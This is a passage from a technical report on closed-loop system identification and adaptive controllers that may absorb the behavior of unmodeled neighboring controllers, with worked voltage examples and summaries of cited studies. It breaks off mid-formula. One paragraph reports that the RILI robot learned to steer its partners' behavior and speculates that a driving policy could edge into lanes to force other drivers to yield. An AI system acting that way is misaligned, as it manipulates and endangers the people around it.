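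*Joint input-output methods* treat the input and output together as responses to the excitation. After the same pulse, u₁ is 1, −0.2 and −0.04 at successive steps. The first response of x shows that one unit of u₁ raises x by 1. One step later, x is 0.2 after u₁ has subtracted 0.2, so x would have fallen to 0.4 without that input. The engineer needs to record the excitation but doesn't need to know the controller. Evers and colleagues use a version they call indirect, which divides the output's response by the input's response at each frequency. According to *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026), joint methods are largely limited to linear systems, and in theory their estimates can vary without bound when the noise is small.

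The *dual-Youla method* uses the fact that the old controller kept the system stable. Sugie and Maruta (2020), in *On simplification of Dual-Youla approach for closed-loop identification*, describe it for a controller K with u = r − Ky. The engineer first chooses any nominal system that K stabilizes, and writes both K and the nominal system as ratios of stable parts, K = N_K/D_K and N₀/D₀, scaled so that D₀D_K + N₀N_K = 1. For one input and one output, every linear system P that K stabilizes then has the form

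$$P = \frac{N_0 + Q D_K}{D_0 - Q N_K},$$

where Q is stable. The engineer combines the recorded signals into α = D_K u + N_K y and β = D₀y − N₀u. Since α equals D_K r, it contains no noise, and fitting β to α gives Q without the bias from feedback. The formula then turns Q into P.

In the voltage example, K is 0.2, and the nominal system can be one that does not respond, with N₀ = 0 and D₀ = 1. Then α is r, β is x, and Q is the response 1, 0.2, 0.04 from the indirect method. The formula removes the old controller's effect and again gives 0.4. The advantage is that, as long as Q is stable, noise in it cannot produce a system that the old controller fails to stabilize.

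Sugie and Maruta also found that the method tolerates errors in the assumed controller. They simulated a steel ball held in the air by an electromagnet, a system that is unstable without control, and generated 100 data sets. They deliberately gave a simplified version of the method the wrong controller, and its estimates still had no significant bias. Two direct methods did worse on the same data. If the assumed controller is wrong, α contains some noise again, but only in proportion to the difference between the assumed and actual controllers. They tested this on only one simulated system, so errors in the controller could matter more if they were larger or the system were different.

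### The neighbor that stays in the estimate

At best, these methods remove only the effect of the engineer's own controller. If both controllers were disconnected, the voltage x would keep its value forever, so its true factor is 1. The neighbor causes all of the estimated decay to 40% per step, but the engineer can't tell from the estimate whether the cause is the neighbor or electrical resistance. The engineer has correctly identified the effective plant, which includes the neighbor, but could easily mistake it for the physical system alone.

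This mistake is harmless while the neighbor stays the same. A controller trained in a simulator with a factor of 0.4 learns a gain of 0.4 and removes each disturbance in one step, both in the simulator and on the real line. If the neighbor disconnects, 60% of a disturbance remains after each step. If its owner raises its gain to 1.6, the voltage oscillates forever. The simulator cannot predict either outcome because it contains no neighbor that a developer could disconnect or retune. Domain randomization may not help. A developer who varied the estimate by 50% either way would train on factors from 0.2 to 0.6, but a line without the neighbor has a factor of 1.

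A careful developer who knows that the line has a neighbor with a gain of 0.6 might make a different mistake and add that neighbor to the identified model. The simulator then contains the neighbor twice, with a factor of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the learned controller gets a gain of −0.2. On the real line, this leaves 60% of a disturbance after each step, the same as if the neighbor had gone offline and the controller were correcting too little.

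Without excitation, the engineer cannot separate even the effect of their own controller. The old controller's input is then always exactly −0.2x, so the data only show that x shrinks to 20% of its value at each step. Any factor a and input effect b that satisfy a − 0.2b = 0.2 fit the data equally well.

| Decay factor, a | Effect of u₁, b | Gain that looks best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (correct) | 1 (correct) | 0.4 |
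| 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0 | any |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |

Adding r solves this, and so does changing the old controller's gain partway through the recording. With a gain of 0.3, x shrinks to 10% of its previous value at each step, and only the correct pair fits both parts of the recording. A controller that responds to earlier values of x would also break the exact link between x and u₁.

### Which signals separate a neighbor from the physics

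Engineers can separate a neighboring controller's effect from the physics if they measure the right signals. In the earlier example of two heated rooms, each heater has a gain of 1 to its own room and 0.8 to the other. Thermostat 2 now has a gain of 1 and no integral action. An engineer varies heater 1 at random while the people in room 2 change their target temperature at random. The estimated gain for heater 1 depends on which signals the engineer uses to fit the settled temperature of room 1.

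| Signals in the fit | Estimated gain of heater 1 |
|---|---|
| Heater 1 | 0.68 |
| Heaters 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Heater 1 and the temperature of room 2 | 0.36 |

Each of the three results is correct under a different condition. The gain is 0.68 while thermostat 2 keeps its present settings, 1 if heater 2 stays constant, and 0.36 if thermostat 2 keeps its room at a constant temperature. A developer who wants to add an explicit neighbor model needs the gain of 1, and so has to record the neighbor's actions as well as its measurements.

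The results also depend on what causes the variation in room 2. If unmeasured drafts caused it instead of target changes, the fit with room 2's temperature would also give 1. If nothing in room 2 varied independently, heater 2 would follow heater 1 exactly, and a fit with both heaters could not separate their effects.

In larger networks, the same reasoning applies to each path. To recover the link from one input to one output, engineers need a measured signal on every other route between the two and on every loop that leads back to the output. Unmeasured disturbances must not affect both the output and the signals used to explain it, unless the noise model accounts for them. Van den Hof, Dankers and co-workers have derived such conditions for networks of linear systems.

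Evers and colleagues demonstrate the two-controller case on a pair of motors joined by a flexible coupling. If engineers excite only the first loop and divide its output response by its input response, they get the effective plant, which includes the other loop's controller. To recover the physics alone, they have to excite both loops independently, measure all inputs and outputs, and divide the whole matrices of responses instead of single entries. The two calculations gave clearly different models of the real motors. Engineers who tune loops one after another need the first model, so Evers and colleagues do not treat it as an error, and it is unsuitable only if the other controller might change.

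One company usually runs both motors, so its engineers can add test signals to both control loops. A developer of cruise controls cannot add a test signal to another driver's pedal inputs and has to rely on variation that occurs naturally. A truck's braking provides useful variation for identifying how the driver behind it responds, because the truck does not respond to that driver. Two drivers negotiating a merge respond to each other, so a rule fitted directly to one driver's responses can partly describe how the other driver responds instead.

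### Power-system loads

Power engineers face this problem when they model a *load*, the equipment that draws power at one point on the grid. The voltage affects the load's current, and the rest of the grid responds to that current, which changes the voltage. *Closed-Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the recorded relation between voltage and current therefore reflects both the load's behavior and the grid's.

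The mixture depends on where the disturbances start. If they all start elsewhere on the grid, the data show how the load responds to voltage. If they all start inside the load, for example because a motor's mechanical burden varies, the data show how the grid responds to the load. Engineers have usually used recordings of large external events, such as short circuits, for which the feedback hardly matters. Such recordings are rare. Small random fluctuations are available at any time, but they often start inside the load.

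Li and colleagues tested the hardest case in a simulated grid with three generators, where the only disturbance was random variation in one motor's torque. They estimated the motor's parameters with a direct method that included a noise model, once with the disturbance correctly placed in the torque and once with it in the wrong equation. They also tried the traditional fit, which ignores the feedback.

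| Motor parameter | True value | Correct noise model | Wrong noise model | Traditional fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-state reactance | 3.68 | 3.21 | 1.15 | 158.86 |
| Transient reactance | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.188 | 0.148 |
| Inertia constant | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.15 | 2.06 |
| Rotor time constant | 0.576 | 0.471 | 0.201 | 45.73 |

The traditional fit gave a rotor time constant about 80 times too large but a nearly correct inertia constant, so one plausible parameter is poor evidence that the others are correct. With the correct noise model, all the estimates were usable, though the rotor time constant was still 18% too low. Li and colleagues knew where the disturbance was because they had placed it themselves. An engineer with a real recording would have to guess, and assuming the wrong location gave an inertia constant less than a tenth of the true value.

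The direct method worked here without external excitation, which is consistent with the voltage example because the feedback is different. Li and colleagues explain that identification is impossible if the feedback is a constant gain and nothing excites the loop from outside. The grid's response to a load has complex dynamics, so it doesn't tie voltage to current as rigidly as a fixed gain ties u₁ to x.

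### Neural models with stability guarantees

The classical methods mostly assume linear systems. Boroujeni and colleagues extended the idea behind the dual-Youla method to neural networks in 2025, and Meroi and colleagues, from the same group, developed it further in 2026. Their model consists of a trainable network S that is always stable and an internal copy of the known controller K. In their notation, the real input is u = r + K(y), and the model's prediction is

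$$\hat y = S\big(u - K(\hat y)\big).$$

When the old controller runs this model without noise, its contribution to u cancels the internal copy, so the output is S(r). Training therefore fits S to the recorded excitation and output, as if there were no feedback. Afterwards, the engineer puts the internal copy of K back to get a model of the system without its controller.

Meroi and colleagues prove that this form includes every system that K stabilizes. They also prove that K stabilizes every model of this form, provided that K is stable and that small changes in its input cause proportionately small changes in its output. A controller with pure integral action does not meet these conditions, because a brief error changes its output permanently. The second proof therefore does not cover many common industrial controllers.

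In one simulation, Meroi and colleagues used a system that was unstable without control and trained each model 40 times. In 25% of the runs, an ordinary neural network trained by the direct method gave a model that the old controller could not stabilize. This never happened with the new form, but its direct version learned a system that was stable without control. Only the indirect version, trained on r, reliably reproduced the instability.

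In a second simulation of the robot, only its position was measured. The table gives the accuracy of the direct and indirect versions, where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average position. Each cell gives the score with the old controller running, then without it.

| Excitation and noise in training | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation 1, no noise | 95.3 / −27.6 | 96.5 / 64.4 |
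| Excitation 10, no noise | 92.3 / 83.2 | 92.0 / 87.0 |
| Excitation 10, noise 0.5 | 91.7 / 79.0 | 91.7 / 84.3 |
| Excitation 10, noise 2 | 87.8 / −7.0 | 82.7 / 60.9 |

With the strongest noise, the direct model predicts better than the indirect one while the old controller is running, but is useless without it. A developer who checked the two models only against data from normal operation would wrongly choose the direct model. The old controller hides errors in the model by keeping the robot close to its target, and a learned controller may not keep it as close. In the first row, weak excitation causes the same failure without any noise, because the data then contain little besides the old controller's own behavior.

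The guarantees are narrower than the results might suggest. For linear systems, the indirect version converges to the true system as data accumulate, if the network can represent that system and the excitation is varied enough. For nonlinear systems, a bias remains that grows roughly with the square of the noise. The stability guarantee covers only the controller used to collect the data, but a training simulator is meant to produce a different one.

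Meroi and colleagues also give an upper bound on the model's average prediction error that holds with 90% probability. It becomes informative with as few as four recordings. But the proof applies to a model drawn from an ideal probability distribution that the program can only approximate, so the bound does not strictly cover the model an engineer would use. The proof also assumes that future data come from the same conditions as the recordings, including the settings of any neighbor that was running at the time.

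None of these simulations contained a second controller. If one had, the network would have learned the neighbor's feedback as part of the system, just as the linear methods included it in the value of 0.4.

### What to record with the data

A developer can avoid many of these errors by recording more than inputs and outputs, and the neighbor's settings are the most useful addition. If the neighbor's gain was 0.6 one month and 0.9 the next, the identified factor is 0.4 for the first month and 0.1 for the second. A developer who knows both gains can infer from the difference that each unit of the neighbor's input changes x by 1, and so that the physical factor is 1. If the developer doesn't know when the gain changed, a single fit to both months gives about 0.25, which is wrong for both.

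Settings include gains, delays, targets and the range of errors a controller ignores. A software update can change all of these at once, so the version matters too. In West Murray, new inverter settings removed the oscillations, so recordings from before and after the change come from different systems. In traffic, the equivalent information would be the manufacturer, software version and selected time gap of nearby cruise controls, although other owners may not share it.

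A controller with constant settings can still switch between modes. An inverter that reaches its output limit stops responding to the voltage, and a driver may turn cruise control off. The developer should therefore record when each neighbor was connected, when it was in automatic mode and when it was at a limit. A model fitted to a mix of these periods averages their behavior, and the neighbor may never have behaved that way.

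The excitation, r, also needs its own record, because the indirect and joint methods depend on it and it can't be reliably reconstructed from noisy signals. The record should include deliberate test signals, target changes and switching on the line, with timestamps accurate enough to show which signal changed first. The developer's own controller needs to be recorded in the same detail, because an error in its recorded gain directly causes an error in an indirect estimate.

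Meroi and colleagues provide some evidence that such information helps more than a larger model does. They trained on 60 recordings of the robot from 12 areas with different patterns of friction, then tested it in six new areas. A model given the friction map scored 86.6 on average, and one without it scored 42.2. Giving the second model 15 times as many parameters did not help. A neighbor's settings might be harder to use than a friction map, because friction does not respond to a robot the way a neighbor does. But a model without those settings has to fit one compromise to all of its neighbors, just as the model without the map had to fit one to all of the areas.

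If the neighbors' owners disclose nothing, the developer can still label the identified model with the dates of its data and the neighbors that were connected. Anyone who reuses the model then knows not to add those neighbors again, and that they may need to repeat the identification when one of them changes.

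## Residual and adaptive policies that absorb neighbor behavior

If a neighbor's owner changes its settings while a controller is running, records of the old settings do not help the controller. Developers can instead let the controller compensate by itself. A residual policy learns during training to correct an existing controller, while a context encoder lets a policy change its behavior during operation. Either can compensate for a neighbor that the developer never modeled, so the controller may come to depend on that neighbor without anyone noticing.

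### How the two designs work

In the voltage example, suppose a residual policy learns to correct an old controller that has a gain of 0.2 and shares the line with a neighbor whose gain is also 0.2. The best combined gain for the old controller and the correction is 0.8, so the policy learns a correction of −0.6x. Without the neighbor, it would have learned −0.8x. The correction therefore includes an allowance for the neighbor, but nobody could tell this from the number −0.6 alone, because it also makes up for the old controller's low gain.

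A context encoder is a network that compresses the last H states and actions into a short vector z, which the policy receives along with the current state:

$$z_t = e(s_{t-H:t-1},\, a_{t-H:t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t, z_t).$$

The networks' weights stay the same during operation, but z changes with recent events and the policy's behavior changes with it.

Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar and co-workers published for legged robots in 2021, trains such a system in two stages. The simulator's physical parameters ξ are available during training, so the first stage trains a network μ that compresses them into a code and a policy that uses it. A real robot cannot look up its own ξ. The second stage therefore trains another network, φ, to estimate the code from the recent history h:

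$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\phi(h_t) - \mu(\xi)\big\|^2.$$

Nakhaei, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Residual Learning and Context Encoding for Adaptive Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, train an encoder without access to ξ. They add a decoder that predicts the next state from the current state, the action and z. Training therefore encourages the encoder to include in z whatever improves the prediction, which could include a neighbor's behavior.

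### One code for physics and neighbors

An encoder has the same difficulty as the engineer in the previous section, who could not tell a neighbor's feedback from electrical resistance. Suppose the voltage decays to a fraction a of its value at each step without any controllers, so that

$$x(t+1) = (a - k_2)\,x(t) + u_1(t).$$

A line with a = 1 and a neighbor of gain 0.2 produces the same histories as a line with a = 0.8 and no neighbor, so any encoder must give both the same z. If a grid operator then announces that all other regulators are going offline, the policy needs a gain of 1 on the first line and 0.8 on the second, but z does not indicate which gain is correct.

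The same ambiguity arises with drones. When one drone flies below another, it needs more thrust to hover because the upper drone pushes air down on it, just as it would need more thrust to carry a heavier load. The two cases produce different histories only once the thrust varies, because a heavier drone accelerates less for each extra unit of thrust. A residual policy trained in steady hover could learn the right correction for either case and still fail when the other drone flies away.

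A history may also not show all of the neighbor's rule. A neighbor that ignores deviations below 0.1 and corrects larger ones with a gain of 1.2 appears absent while deviations stay small. The encoder would then lead the policy to use a gain of 1, and the first large disturbance would start a growing oscillation.

The training target also matters. In Rapid Motor Adaptation, the code represents physical parameters, so the second network can represent a neighbor's influence only as a change in physics. Suppose it was trained without neighbors, on lines with a between 0.8 and 1. A real neighbor with a gain of 1.4 makes the line's factor −0.4. If the network's estimates stay within their training range, its lowest estimate is 0.8. The policy would then set k₁ to 0.8, and x would grow in magnitude by 20% at every step.

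To separate the two influences, a developer could train two codes with different tasks:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = d(s_t, a_t, b_t, z^{\text{phys}}), \qquad \hat b_t = g(s_t, z^{\text{nbr}}).$$

The first code helps predict the next state given everyone's actions, including the neighbor's action b, and the second helps predict b. Training has to vary the physics and the neighbors independently, because a single code could represent both if every slippery road came with cautious drivers. The simulator always provides b, but the deployed controller has to measure it. A car can observe how its neighbors move, but a voltage regulator may have no access to another inverter's output.

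### When neighbors change or adapt

A controller that has adapted to k₂ = 0.2 uses k₁ = 0.8. If the neighbor's owner raises k₂ to 1.4, each step multiplies the deviation x by 1 − 0.8 − 1.4 = −1.2 until the controller adapts again. Without noise, the controller can calculate the new k₂ from one step. It then switches to k₁ = −0.4, so a deviation that starts at 1 goes to −1.2 and then to 0.

With noisy measurements, the controller would average several estimates. Averaging more of them makes it steadier while the neighbor stays the same, but the old estimates delay its response to a new neighbor. If it averages the last ten, its estimate of k₂ rises by 0.12 per step, and a deviation of 1 peaks at about 1.3 before it shrinks. If it averages the last hundred, the same deviation peaks at more than 5.

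If the neighbor adapts too, the two controllers can keep undoing each other's changes, as the two regulators with memory did in an earlier example. The table shows how strongly the timing and size of the changes affect the result when each controller sets its gain to 1 minus the other's last gain. The pairs are the gains of controllers 1 and 2 at successive steps.

| How they adapt | Gains | x after a disturbance of 1 |
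|---|---|---|
| Both at once | (0.3, 0.3), (0.7, 0.7), (0.3, 0.3), … | 1, 0.4, −0.16, −0.06, 0.03 |
| In turns | (0.3, 0.3), (0.7, 0.3), (0.7, 0.3), … | 1, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Both at once, moving halfway | (0.3, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5), … | 1, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Both at once, from −0.2 | (−0.2, −0.2), (1.2, 1.2), (−0.2, −0.2), … | 1, 1.4, −1.96, −2.74, 3.84 |

In the first row, the gains never settle but the voltage does, so a developer who monitored only the voltage would miss the problem. The last row could occur if each controller had previously shared a line with a neighbor of gain 1.2. Both controllers then start with the gain that was best for that neighbor, and the voltage grows by 40% per step.

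Unlike taking turns, moving only part of the way requires no coordination between owners. If n controllers each move a fraction η of the way to their target at the same time, the distance of their total gain from 1 is multiplied by 1 − nη at each step, so they settle only if nη is below 2. Two controllers can each move halfway and settle, but with four the total swings around 1 forever. A developer who tests an adaptive controller with one adaptive neighbor may therefore choose an adaptation speed that fails with several.

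### Adapting to a changed body

Nakhaei and colleagues combined a residual policy with a context encoder and tested it on simulated robots that hop, run or walk. They first trained a base policy on recorded data and then kept it fixed. In the second phase, they scaled the mass of each body part and the damping of each joint by random factors between 0.75 and 1.25 at the start of every episode.

The base policy acts alone for the first ten steps. After that, the encoder turns the last ten states and actions into eight numbers, and the residual policy receives these, the current state and the base policy's action. The robot then carries out

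$$a_t = 0.75\,a_t^{\text{base}} + 0.25\,a_t^{\text{res}}.$$

The encoder learns from predictions up to five steps ahead and from predictions of other moments in the same episode. Another term rewards similar codes throughout an episode. This suits a robot whose mass stays constant within an episode, but a neighbor can change its behavior at any time, and the term would then penalize the encoder for tracking the change.

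The weights of 0.75 and 0.25 also limit how much the residual policy can compensate. Suppose the base controller in the voltage example has a gain of 0.8, its neighbor switches to 1.4, and the residual output is limited to between −1 and 1. The correction can then move x by at most 0.25 per step. A deviation of 1 becomes −0.75, then 0.5, −0.25 and 0, so removing it takes four steps even if the encoder identifies the new neighbor immediately.

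The table gives average normalized scores over ten training runs of 250,000 steps. For the first three robots, the base policy's data came from a half-trained policy.

| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context encoder and residual | 94.7 | 92.9 | 90.8 | 100 |
| Memory network and residual | 65.2 | 40.6 | 32.8 | 98.2 |
| Memory network, no base policy | 35.6 | 9.2 | 13.0 | 92.8 |
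| PEARL (context encoder, no base policy) | 43.4 | 64.7 | 16.6 | 74.7 |
| Adaptive BC (no memory) | 102.6 | 83.4 | 73.0 | 72.7 |
| PEX (no memory) | 70.0 | 63.0 | 80.6 | 76.4 |

Adding a base policy clearly helped the memory network. The benefit of adaptation is less consistent, because Adaptive BC did best on the hopper without using any history. Nakhaei and colleagues suspect that it learned to push harder whatever the robot's mass. To test this, they added a pendulum-balancing task, where pushing harder does not work, and varied the pendulum's mass from a quarter to five times its default. Three of the four methods with memory did much better than the two without it. The fourth, PEARL, did not, although it also infers a context, so an encoder does not guarantee useful adaptation.

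The combined method also did better than Adaptive BC on almost all hoppers with altered joint friction or foot length, neither of which had varied in training. The evidence that the code itself captures the changed dynamics is weaker. Nakhaei and colleagues infer this from the decoder's close predictions of ten steps of a hopper's motion, but the decoder also receives states and actions, so its accuracy does not show how much the code contributes. Each robot was alone in its simulator, so the experiments did not test whether the code would represent a neighbor.

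### Partners who respond and partners who don't

*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) varies the partner but not the physics. Its method, RILI, is for a robot that interacts with a partner repeatedly, for ten time steps at a time. The partner keeps one strategy during each interaction and may change it before the next. The robot observes only its own states, actions and rewards.

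RILI infers a partner's strategy and the rule by which the partner changes it. One encoder turns the record of a meeting into a code z for the strategy, and is trained so that a decoder can reconstruct the robot's rewards from z and the robot's motion. A second encoder turns the last four strategy codes into a code p for the rule. A third network predicts the next strategy from z, p and the last meeting. The policy receives this prediction, p and a measure of uncertainty. In a driving task, z could represent the lane that a slower driver will move into, and p could represent whether that driver copies the robot's last lane or ignores it.

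Parekh and Losey simulated this driving task, a robot arm reaching for the object its partner has in mind, and a game in which the robot chases a hidden partner around a circle. Some partners responded to everything the robot did. Others responded to only some of its behavior; for example, one moved clockwise if the robot ended outside the circle and otherwise stayed put. Still others followed a fixed pattern. After each meeting, the partner's rule had a 1% chance of changing.

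In all three tasks, RILI eventually performed about as well as a robot that was told its partner's strategy. LILI, an earlier method that assumes every partner follows the same rule, performed closer to a policy with no partner model. In another version of the chase, RILI met about 300 partners over 30,000 meetings and again did about as well as the informed robot. But each of those partners moved around the circle by a constant step whatever the robot did, so this version shows that RILI can infer a step size that differs between partners. The evidence about partners who respond to the robot comes from the tasks with only four or five rules.

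Four new rules based on survey answers were harder for it. Performance dropped at first, then recovered over 1,000 meetings as the networks kept learning. The codes alone were evidently not enough for rules so different from those in training.

Parekh and Losey also derive a bound on performance with new partners. With costs scaled from 0 to 1 and N training partners, the expected cost exceeds the measured average by at most

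$$\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability 1 − δ, where D_KL measures how far the learned distribution of codes is from its starting point. Even if D_KL were zero, this margin at 95% probability would be 0.49 for 10 partners and 0.26 for 40. The bound assumes that new partners come from the same distribution as the old ones, which a developer can guarantee for simulated partners but hardly for people.

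Two experiments used people. In the first, 22 participants played the chase, and RILI caught them 37% more often than LILI over 15,000 rounds. In the second, 11 participants chose colored blocks while a robot arm tried to match them. The robot had trained with simulated partners who copied, avoided or ignored it, and it then had 30 rounds with each person. RILI matched more blocks than LILI with 10 of the 11. The other participant used a pattern with RILI that had not occurred in training. LILI reached for the middle block 86.7% of the time, although participants chose it in only a third of rounds. One would expect this from a robot that cannot predict its partner, since the middle block is never far from the right one. Participants had to keep to one pattern, so the experiment did not test how quickly RILI detects a change.

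RILI can also learn to influence its partner's behavior. In the simulated chase, the robot sometimes ended inside the circle and sometimes outside it, which kept a responsive partner moving back and forth near the robot's starting point. Human players also hid in the half of the circle nearer the robot more often with RILI than with LILI. A similar driving policy might learn to edge into other drivers' lanes to make them give way. A developer would have to penalize this behavior in the reward to prevent it.

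Parekh and Losey suggest what z and p could represent but evaluate them by the robot's performance, so the claim that z represents strategy and p represents the partner's rule is an inference from RILI's success. Because the strategy encoder learns from rewards, a change in physics that altered the rewards would probably affect z too.

### Many vehicles, one kind of driver

The wave-damping controller in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* uses a context encoder and drives the third car in a line. The first car follows recorded speeds, and a single car-following formula controls the second car and every car behind the third. Training varies six properties of the vehicle and road, including brake strength and tire grip, but none of the formula's parameters, so the encoder isn't trained to distinguish one kind of driver from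 another.

The controller also becomes less cautious as it collects data. For each action, it estimates a distribution of future safety penalties, which rise when a car closes in quickly on the one ahead. It first evaluates actions by only the highest penalties in this distribution, then gradually includes lower ones. The results below come from simulations in which most car and road parameters varied over wider ranges than in training. The last column is the variation in the controlled car's speed divided by the variation in the speed of the car ahead.

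| Method | Reward | Safety cost (limit 20) | Speed variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context encoder with adjustable caution | 365 | 16.8 | 0.47 |
| SPiDR (pessimistic safety estimates in training) | 280 | 18.5 | 0.47 |
| Domain randomization | 405 | 21.6 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial training | 366 | 27.8 | 0.53 |
| Training in one condition | 284 | 31.0 | 0.50 |

The encoder has the lowest safety cost, but the difference between it and SPiDR is smaller than the spread of the results. The braking test was hard because the brakes had 50% to 100% of their normal strength in training but only 20% to 50% in the test. The proof of safety assumes that the real system falls within the training distribution, so it does not guarantee a result this good. No test changed how the other drivers behaved.

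A different driver would still affect the encoder, because its inputs include the safety cost and the speed and distance of the car behind. If that driver followed very closely, the cost would rise, and the encoder would have to represent this with codes it had learned for weak brakes or a slippery road. The resulting caution might happen to help, but it might also make the car brake earlier, which is risky with another car close behind.

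The method assumes that the environment stays fixed after deployment, and the paper leaves sudden changes, such as ice, to future work. A changing neighbor is especially hard to handle because the encoder ignores the order of its data. A history that is half from a neighbor with a gain of 0.2 and half from one with a gain of 1.4 could look like a neighbor with a gain of 0.8. The controller also becomes less cautious as it collects data, so if a neighbor's software changes after a month, the controller is at its least cautious.

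### Estimating a partner explicitly

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hidden code with a list that people can read. Each entry is 1 if the partner can do something, such as chop vegetables, and 0 otherwise. After each task, the program draws 500 possible lists, plans how the team would have acted under each, and keeps those whose plans resemble what happened. It sets an entry in its estimate to 1 if that entry is 1 in more than half of the lists kept so far. It then plans the next task with this estimate but carries out only its own part.

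Researchers can check a readable estimate against the truth. In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimate's error was close to zero after five tasks. The share of the program's actions that the partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 30% with a capable partner and below 5% with a limited one.

In Overcooked, the estimates improved but coordination hardly did. After five tasks, the error was between 0.18 and 0.20. The values suggest that this is the share of wrong entries, which would mean about two of the ten were wrong. The program assigned fewer impossible actions to its partner, but the number of corrections barely changed for two of the three partner types. Tisnikar and colleagues explain that capabilities determine which plans are possible, not which one the partner will choose. In the voltage example, a regulator's maximum output would be a capability. Knowing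 it would help establish the limits on what the regulator can do, but not its gain.

The program did worse with 225 recordings of 15 people. Its errors for three sets of restrictions were 0.49, 0.75 and 0.46, while random guessing would give 0.5. It calculated a single plan for each list of capabilities, and people often acted differently from that plan, so it rejected correct lists. A second version compares each recording with up to 50 plans and accepts a list if any of them fits, which reduced the errors to 0.29, 0.39 and 0.27. However, the person in the first and third sets lacked only three of the ten capabilities, so assuming that they could do everything would have given an error of 0.30, only slightly worse than the second version.

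### Testing for a hidden dependence on neighbors

Only Tisnikar and colleagues compared their estimates with known facts about the partner. Developers can get similar evidence for a hidden code in a simulator, where they control both the physics and the neighbors.

A developer can test the controller by replacing the neighbor while holding the physics fixed, then changing the physics while holding the neighbor fixed. The developer records the controller's performance and the encoder's code immediately after each change and again later. If a new neighbor shifts the code in the same way a change in friction does, the encoder is using one code for both. A residual policy without an encoder cannot recover after the neighbor is replaced, so any loss of performance shows how closely its correction fitted the old neighbor.

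Another is to train a separate classifier to predict the neighbor's identity from z, but its accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the code in the voltage example is a − k₂, and the developer tests two lines with two neighbors each.

| | k₂ = 0.2 | k₂ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| a = 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Codes of 0.4 and 0.8 identify the neighbor, but a code of 0.6 could come from either one, so the classifier can only guess. Its accuracy is 75%, well above the 50% expected by chance, even though the code does not separate the neighbor from the physics at all. If the developer had tested only the line with a = 1, the accuracy would have been 100%. The developer should also train a second classifier on the current state alone, because neighbors can produce different voltages or speeds that identify them without the encoder.

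Even a code that identifies the neighbor perfectly may have no effect on the policy. The developer can test this by freezing z at its value from before a swap and comparing the result with normal operation. Freezing only the networks' weights is not enough, because the encoders can still infer new codes. Parekh and Losey froze RILI's weights and reunited it with its first five simulated partners, and it still performed well because its encoders kept inferring codes from recent meetings. The swaps also need to be large enough to make the old gain dangerous. In the voltage example, if k₂ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, a controller frozen at k₁ = 0.8 still removes 70% of a deviation per step, so adaptation adds little. If k₂ rises to 1.4, the frozen controller becomes unstable, while the adaptive one recovers in two steps.

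## Shared simulators and shared blind spots

A swap test reveals a controller's dependence on a neighbor only if the developer thinks to replace that neighbor, and many developers take their neighbors from the same source. Driving researchers use the IDM cars that come with nuPlan, and grid planners study a new solar farm in a common model of the existing plants. If a shared model is wrong, controllers from different developers may all be unprepared for the same conditions.

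### What a common error adds

Suppose three controllers each fail in 1% of conditions. If their failures are independent, all three fail together in one in a million conditions (0.01³). If every failure comes from the same error in a shared neighbor model, all three fail in the same 1% of conditions, so they fail together ten thousand times as often. Testing one controller at a time can't distinguish these cases, because each controller fails in 1% of conditions in both.

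Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Let p be each controller's failure rate and c the share of its failures that have a common cause, which reliability engineers call the beta factor. If the other failures are independent and p is small,

$$P(\text{all three fail}) \approx c\,p + (1-c)^3p^3.$$

With p and c both at 1%, the three fail together in about 101 of every million conditions. So if only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, joint failure is about a hundred times as likely as with full independence.

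A common cause concentrates failures without changing their average number. If a thousand cars each fail in 1% of conditions, an average of ten fail at a time. If the failures are independent, the number almost never exceeds 25. If all the cars fail in the same conditions, none fail in 99% of conditions and all thousand fail in the rest.

In the voltage example, suppose each developer uses a simulator with one neighbor, whose gain averages 0.5. The best response is a gain of 0.5, so every developer chooses it. With n of these controllers on one line, each step multiplies the voltage deviation by 1 − 0.5n.

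| Controllers on the line | Factor per step | After a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Gone in one step |
| 3 | −0.5 | Fades |
| 4 | −1 | Flips sign forever |
| 5 | −1.5 | Grows by 50% per step |

The line is unstable with five controllers, yet all five developers would have measured good performance in their own tests, and an outside reviewer using the same simulator would have confirmed their results.

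Independent errors partly cancel. Suppose 25 controllers share a line, the ideal gain for each is 0.04, and each developer's choice is off by 0.05. If all the gains are too high, they total 25 × 0.09 = 2.25 and the line is unstable. If each gain is independently as likely to be too high as too low, the total usually stays within about 0.25 of the ideal total of 1, and the chance of instability is roughly one in 50,000.

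### New traffic for an old benchmark

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) tests how much nuPlan's results depend on its IDM traffic. It keeps the scenes and the scoring but replaces the IDM cars with cars controlled by a diffusion model, a neural network that starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible trajectory remains. The model gives each vehicle's position at each moment its own noise level, low for the known past and high for the future. When the tested planner does something unexpected, the simulator inserts the new position of the planner's car, and the network revises the other cars' future trajectories.

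Only some of the cars react. The simulator ranks each car i by a score,

$$I_i = w_d\,e^{-d_i/d_0} + w_v\,\frac{|v_i|}{\max|v|} + w_h\,(1-|\cos\Delta\theta_i|),$$

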